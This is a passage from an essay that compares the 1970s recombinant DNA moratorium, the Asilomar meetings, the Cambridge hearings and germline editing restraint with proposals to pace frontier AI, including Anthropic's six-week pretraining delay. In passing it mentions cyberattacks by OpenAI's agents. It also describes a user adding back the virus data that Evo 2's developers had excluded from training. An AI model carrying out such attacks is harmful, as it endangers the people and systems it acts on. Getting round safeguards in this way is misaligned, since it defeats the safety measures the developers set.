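When the whole field paused in 1974, the main penalty for carrying on was probably disapproval from colleagues, because a young scientist's career depended on a few eminent people, many of whom had signed the letter. The threat of losing NIH money is a less likely explanation, since the NIH guidelines came two years later and Grace notes that nobody enforced the moratorium. Scientists also feared legislation. At the conference, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened the participants with a talk on their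 legal liability if the research harmed anyone, and they produced their recommendations the next day.

The penalty may not have needed to be large, because there was little to gain by cheating. The pause was short, and Berg's committee had limited it to a few experiments, partly so that colleagues would accept it. Stanford could still apply for its patent on gene cloning during the pause. In the terms of the example, a lone racer in 1974 might have got 3.2 instead of 4, and mild disapproval from colleagues would have cancelled the advantage of racing.

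For AI, the penalty would probably have to come from governments. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require American companies to pace their work, with little setup time. Courts could add to the penalty by making companies pay for harm, and Amodei wants to keep that liability in place. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts liability would be enough on its own. Liability would be of no use after a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company responsible, or worse.

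Amodei also says that restraint can help a company recruit. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take an interest in the practice. This may spread good practices that are easy to adopt, but it seems unlikely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress.

A penalty works only if there is some way to detect a company that keeps racing. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. The article also quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thinks Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". If Giansiracusa is right, the numbers in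 the example are wrong, because a firm that expects to win may prefer a race to a joint pause. A regulator could still stop such a firm, but could not count on its help in designing the rules.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

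So a company did pause, without a law requiring it or a promise from its rivals, which is some evidence against the bleak prediction of the two-firm example. But Anthropic gave up much less than it would in a real halt, because its other research went on. Lifland's group at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they thought their model slightly understated the effect.

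They expected more from another of Anthropic's commitments, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Unlike a delay to one training run, the wait applies to every new model, so its effects add up. Lifland's group predicted that if Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimated would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

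In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) got broadly similar results for superintelligence, estimating that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that researchers lose little by waiting because they can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence for either, since both use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI will speed up its own development, which nobody has been able to test against what actually happens. A delay of two or three days to the field also does not mean that the six weeks were wasted, since Amodei's stated purpose was to make one system safer.

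The delay falls well short of what the biologists did in 1974, though. They asked every laboratory in the world to put off the same experiments, while Anthropic put off one training run of its own. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what Anthropic gave up. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs, and another thought that a whistleblower would expose a sham. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

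### What has held back gene-edited babies?

For a long AI pause, the restraint on germline editing looks like a better precedent than the seven-month moratorium. The two are not wholly separate. *Trust in Science* reports that scientists who took part in both presented Asilomar as the start of the same discussion. The main question is whether norms and law held germline editing back or hardly anyone wanted it.

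There is a good case that demand for embryo editing was weak. Parents who use IVF can already avoid passing on most single-gene diseases by screening their embryos and choosing a healthy one. Editing offers a medical benefit only in the rare cases where no healthy embryo exists. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley quoted in *Human Possibilities*, calls editing embryos to treat disease a solution in search of a problem. He expects the real use to be enhancement, or "baby improvement". But height and intelligence depend on thousands of genes, so no single edit will deliver them. The method was also dangerous, because standard CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA and often damaged the embryo's chromosomes. A clinic that offered it illegally would have risked prison and found very few customers.

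Two of these obstacles have begun to ease since 2025. On 1 June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported that base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, could alter disease-related genes in human embryos with far less chromosomal damage. Egli said the work was nowhere near ready for a clinic. The founders of startups such as Origin Genomics evidently expect to have customers.

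The norms have not held up very well under this pressure. The American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy had joined the 2025 call for a ten-year moratorium, and its chief executive said that Egli's work went against it. *Human Possibilities* observes that this rebuke was the only consequence. The case is a little unfair as a test of the older restraint, since Egli's work was the kind of laboratory research that the 2015 summit had accepted. The legal bans on pregnancies are still in place.

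Law and weak demand have probably worked together to restrain germline editing. Few people wanted the procedure, so governments could easily ban it and clinics could easily obey. Embryo screening also gives most patients a substitute, which is one of Greenbaum's conditions for successful restraint. AI companies already have paying customers, and no safer product exists that would satisfy them equally well. The germline bans will become a much closer precedent for AI if they hold after some company can offer parents a safe, effective and lucrative edit.

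## Whether the 1975 meeting was a good way to decide

Most people who cite the 1975 meeting, including many who doubt that AI companies could copy it, assume that it served biology well. Some historians and campaigners disagree. Luis Campos, a Rice University historian, helped to organise a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Asilomar in February 2025. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that he told participants that people remember the original in three competing ways, as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of good science, and as an elitist attempt to escape regulation. Critics who think the meeting disrupted science want fewer restrictions on researchers, while those who think it was elitist want outsiders to help set the restrictions.

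### A small group and a narrow question

The charge of elitism starts with who was invited. Alexander Capron, then a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, was one of only four nonscientists who took part, by his own count in an op-ed excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). Their job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped, not to speak for the public. Capron went beyond that role. Distillations quotes him telling the meeting, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments," because that was "a social decision".

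The organisers also kept the agenda narrow. Participants discussed how to stop organisms from escaping the laboratory, and left aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained the same year that nobody had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, quotes him approvingly, but says the meeting was held behind closed doors, which is hard to reconcile with the attendance of 21 members of the news media.

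Some of the participants' omissions look worse in hindsight. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. He also writes that Paul Berg was horrified to learn, a few weeks before the meeting, of the patent application on gene cloning. Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering, thinks that if the patent had been public knowledge, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a get-rich-quick scheme.

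Berg was open about one motive. He and his colleagues "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", he wrote in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*.

The historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) thinks this way of avoiding public debate did lasting damage. In *Taking responsibility*, published in *Science*, he argues that the meeting's legacy is less any particular rule than an approach to self-regulation in which scientists govern themselves and expect public trust in return. He accepts that this may win them acquiescence and autonomy for a while, but says that in the end it "has engendered reactive distrust".

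A follow-up workshop that Capron organised in 2000 offers some support for this. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that the participants, who included many organisers of the original meetings, agreed that the old model no longer suited new technologies. The fights over genetically modified food in the 1990s had shown them that scientists' assurances about containment did not settle people's commercial, ethical and social worries. But this does not prove that the 1975 meeting caused the distrust. Shoppers might have objected to modified food just as strongly if citizens had helped to write the laboratory rules. And diabetics have used insulin from engineered microbes for decades without much protest, though it came from the same research under the same rules.

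Defenders reply that the narrow agenda made the meeting work. Berg credited its success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. Governments then took up the result. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* notes that the biosafety levels laboratories around the world still use grew out of it. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan says it was right to leave the matter to experts in 1975, when very few people did such work, but he no longer believes that researchers alone should decide how science moves forward.

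Capron's distinction is more useful than Imperiale's because it does not depend on the size of the field. Microbiologists are the right people to judge how long a weakened bacterium survives in a drain, but even in 1975 they could not decide for the people living above the drain whether to accept the risk.

### Did the Future of Life Institute repeat the faults?

Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan argue that the Institute borrowed the worst parts of the biologists' method for its 2017 conference and its 2023 pause letter. These are the main features they compare:

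| | Biologists, 1974–75 | Future of Life Institute, 2017–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | By invitation | By invitation |
| Result | Safety recommendations | 23 voluntary principles |
| Call for a pause | Before the conference, so that experts could meet | Six years after the conference, so that labs and experts could write safety protocols |
| Leaders | Publicly funded scientists | Wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI |
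| Main risks | Laboratory accidents, which participants understood | Future superintelligence |
| Role of the public | No part in setting the agenda | No part in setting the agenda |

Blue and Hogan think the AI version is worse where the two cases differ. They say the Institute used the Asilomar name to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading priority. They also say it kept the public out and strengthened the industry's control over its own regulation. Leading critics of the harm that AI already does, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, did not attend the conference or sign the principles or the letter.

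Blue and Hogan's complaint about the public's role is their best supported. The Institute wanted labs and independent experts to write the safety protocols, and hoped a pause would give society "a chance to adapt". As they point out, adapting to a technology is different from deciding what it should be.

The complaint about industry control fits the 2017 principles, which required no sacrifice from anyone, much better than it fits the letter. In the letter, the Institute wrote that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", and it wanted governments to step in if the labs did not act. An industry trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for that. Blue and Hogan themselves say that a pause conflicts with the industry's pursuit of profit, so it is hard to see how calling for one serves the industry. They could fairly answer that the Institute asked the labs to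 act first and governments to act only if the labs did not, so elected officials would again be reacting to what technical people had or had not done.

Their description of the risks as abstract looks wrong after the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. But they were right that the Institute said little in the letter about harms that researchers had already documented, such as surveillance and racial discrimination.

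### The Cambridge hearings of 1976

Critics who want wider participation have a rival precedent in a 1976 public hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard planned to refit a laboratory there for recombinant DNA work that needed stronger containment. The city council, under Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, called the hearing for 23 June, the day NIH issued its guidelines. Hundreds of people came. NIH sent Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, to explain the science, and the session ran past midnight.

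Distillations reports that two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium on the experiments and a review board of residents. *Cambridge Once Fought Harvard's DNA Research. Now There's a Play About It* (Shugart, 2026) puts the moratorium at six months. The city may have extended it, since the board did not report until December.

The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board had seven members, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a physician, and a clerk at a company that made typewriter ribbons. According to Cambridge Day, none of them had done research in biology. They met twice a week for four months and worked rather like a jury. They visited laboratories at Harvard and MIT, heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and staged a debate between David Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed recombinant DNA research. They agreed unanimously that the research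 should go ahead with safeguards. Cambridge then became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA, and the law more or less copied the NIH guidelines.

Seven people with no training in the field reached conclusions close to those of the experts, so a sceptic could say that the city spent half a year confirming what NIH already knew. The city's law went further than the NIH guidelines by covering private firms. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen, a Cambridge biotechnology company, poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. By then the NIH guidelines were voluntary for everyone, but Biogen still had to answer to the city, and it wanted the city's permission for a plant working at 100 times the permitted scale. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes the company's president sampling water from nearby sewers and taking pointed questions from officials.

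The review board, like the scientists at Asilomar, mostly answered questions about safety. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, said on television in 1977 that the real issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place", a larger question that the hearings did not settle either.

Several articles marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Cambridge hearings applied them to AI. Michael John Gorman, director of the MIT Museum, wrote in the Observer, in a passage quoted by MIT News, that the AI debate offers only "reckless acceleration or fearful prohibition". He argued that Cambridge had found a third path, which "runs through the public rather than around it". Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* uses the hearings to discuss who gets a say in powerful new science. LeMoult (2026) reports in *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* that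 people now see the hearings as a model of public participation.

This looks like more of a consensus than it is, because much of the coverage goes back to a few people. Gorman's article drew on a symposium at his museum on 12 June 2026. MIT's *Michael John Gorman publishes op-ed in the Observer* says he organised it with Campos and the historian Robin Scheffler. A play about the hearings, staged in Cambridge City Hall that month, began with a conversation between Gorman and Campos.

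In Gorman's third path, the city also halted the experiments while the board deliberated, which gave the board time to learn the subject before the work went ahead. Supporters and opponents of an AI pause could therefore cite Cambridge equally easily.

Cambridge's citizens' board would still be hard to copy for AI. The laboratory and the people at risk from it were in the same city, so one council could act for both. People everywhere use AI models trained somewhere else, so a citizens' board for AI would need a national government's backing. The Cambridge board also had detailed NIH guidelines to examine and adapt. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, Aidinoff and Kaiser draw on the histories of nuclear weapons and the polygraph, as well as biotechnology, to argue for continuing democratic oversight of AI. They write that self-policing by experts "is never enough" to earn public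 trust.

### The anniversary meeting of February 2025

The organisers of the 2025 conference, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", tried to answer the complaint about the guest list. They invited about 300 people from 25 countries, including social scientists, artists, campaigners, members of Indigenous groups and many young researchers. AI was part of one of the five themes. The other four were pathogens and bioweapons, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and the future of biotechnology in general.

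The discussions of AI were about its use in biology, so they are not a verdict on whether to pause the training of frontier models. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, written by participants, predicted great benefits from AI in the life sciences but warned that it could also help people make biological weapons. It suggested screening orders for synthetic DNA and other biological molecules, and ranking AI models by risk, much as biosafety levels rank experiments. It acknowledged that many possible safeguards did not exist yet or had not been properly tested.

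They saw an example of how weak voluntary safeguards can be in Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes. Its developers had left the sequences of viruses that infect people out of the training data, but within a month of publication a user had added such data and posted the altered model online.

Participants in the 2025 meeting spent about three months drafting and revising 27 "entreaties" rather than a joint statement. The organisers published an entreaty if at least a tenth of the attendees endorsed it. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) explains that NIH could turn the 1975 scientists' commitment to containment into official rules. An entreaty asks somebody else to act, so its signers promise nothing that a regulator could make binding.

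In *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (2025), Naomi Kosmehl, who attended for the campaign group Save Our Seeds, reports that participants worried more about the public's lack of trust in biotechnology than about safety, and that only two of four planned working groups on AI took place. Cobb was more forgiving. He thought a meeting with no single overriding issue could never have ended as the first one did, and that the entreaties were a beginning.

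Cambridge's experience suggests that a group can include many kinds of people and still agree. The city's board, made up largely of non-experts, reached a unanimous answer because the city had asked it one question and was waiting to act on the reply. The roughly 300 people who met in 2025 took on five themes, and no authority was waiting for a decision. A public inquiry into AI might do better if it had to answer a specific question, such as whether companies should need a licence for the largest training runs.

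Cobb is pessimistic about AI. He concluded from both Asilomar meetings that no technology is inevitable, as Katja Grace had argued. But like Berg, he thinks the time to decide is before large financial interests are involved, and he believes little can now be done about AI until the damage becomes overwhelming.

### The complaint that biologists were too cautious

James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. By 1977 he was calling the affair "hopelessly overblown" and comparing it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. He wanted scientists to get on with their experiments, and he would have liked letting a wider group set the rules, through a citizens' review board, even less than he liked the Asilomar meeting. Decades later, Baltimore answered that things "would have been a lot worse" if the scientists had not acted.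 He may be right, since Congress was considering 16 bills on the research by 1978 even after the scientists had shown restraint.

A more recent version of the complaint is about farming. In *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth trace how governments extended guidelines written for laboratories to crops and livestock. They object that the Cartagena Protocol, an international treaty on biosafety, singles out organisms made with modern biotechnology for scrutiny whether or not the product is risky. The 1975 meeting is only partly to blame for this. It treated one technique as a special case, but it graded its rules by risk, and by January 1980 NIH had put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern.

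*Genetically Modified Organisms*, a Stanford essay subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", describes in its abstract a long-awaited technology, paid for by the US government and mostly American companies, that most scientists and policy elites consider safe but some commentators fear could cause a planet-wide catastrophe. The description fits modified organisms and AI equally well. The abstract neither mentions the 1975 meeting nor says that regulators were too careful, so despite the essay's title, it is poor support for the claim that Asilomar led to excessive caution. It is better evidence that experts can be confident in a technology while serious ethical objections to it remain.

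Some people who want to slow AI see the resistance to genetically modified crops as a possible model. *Go Mobilize*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the protests against them for lessons on pausing AI. Its author, who has taken part in AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians, but spent only ten hours on the possible implications for AI, and so is less sure of that part.
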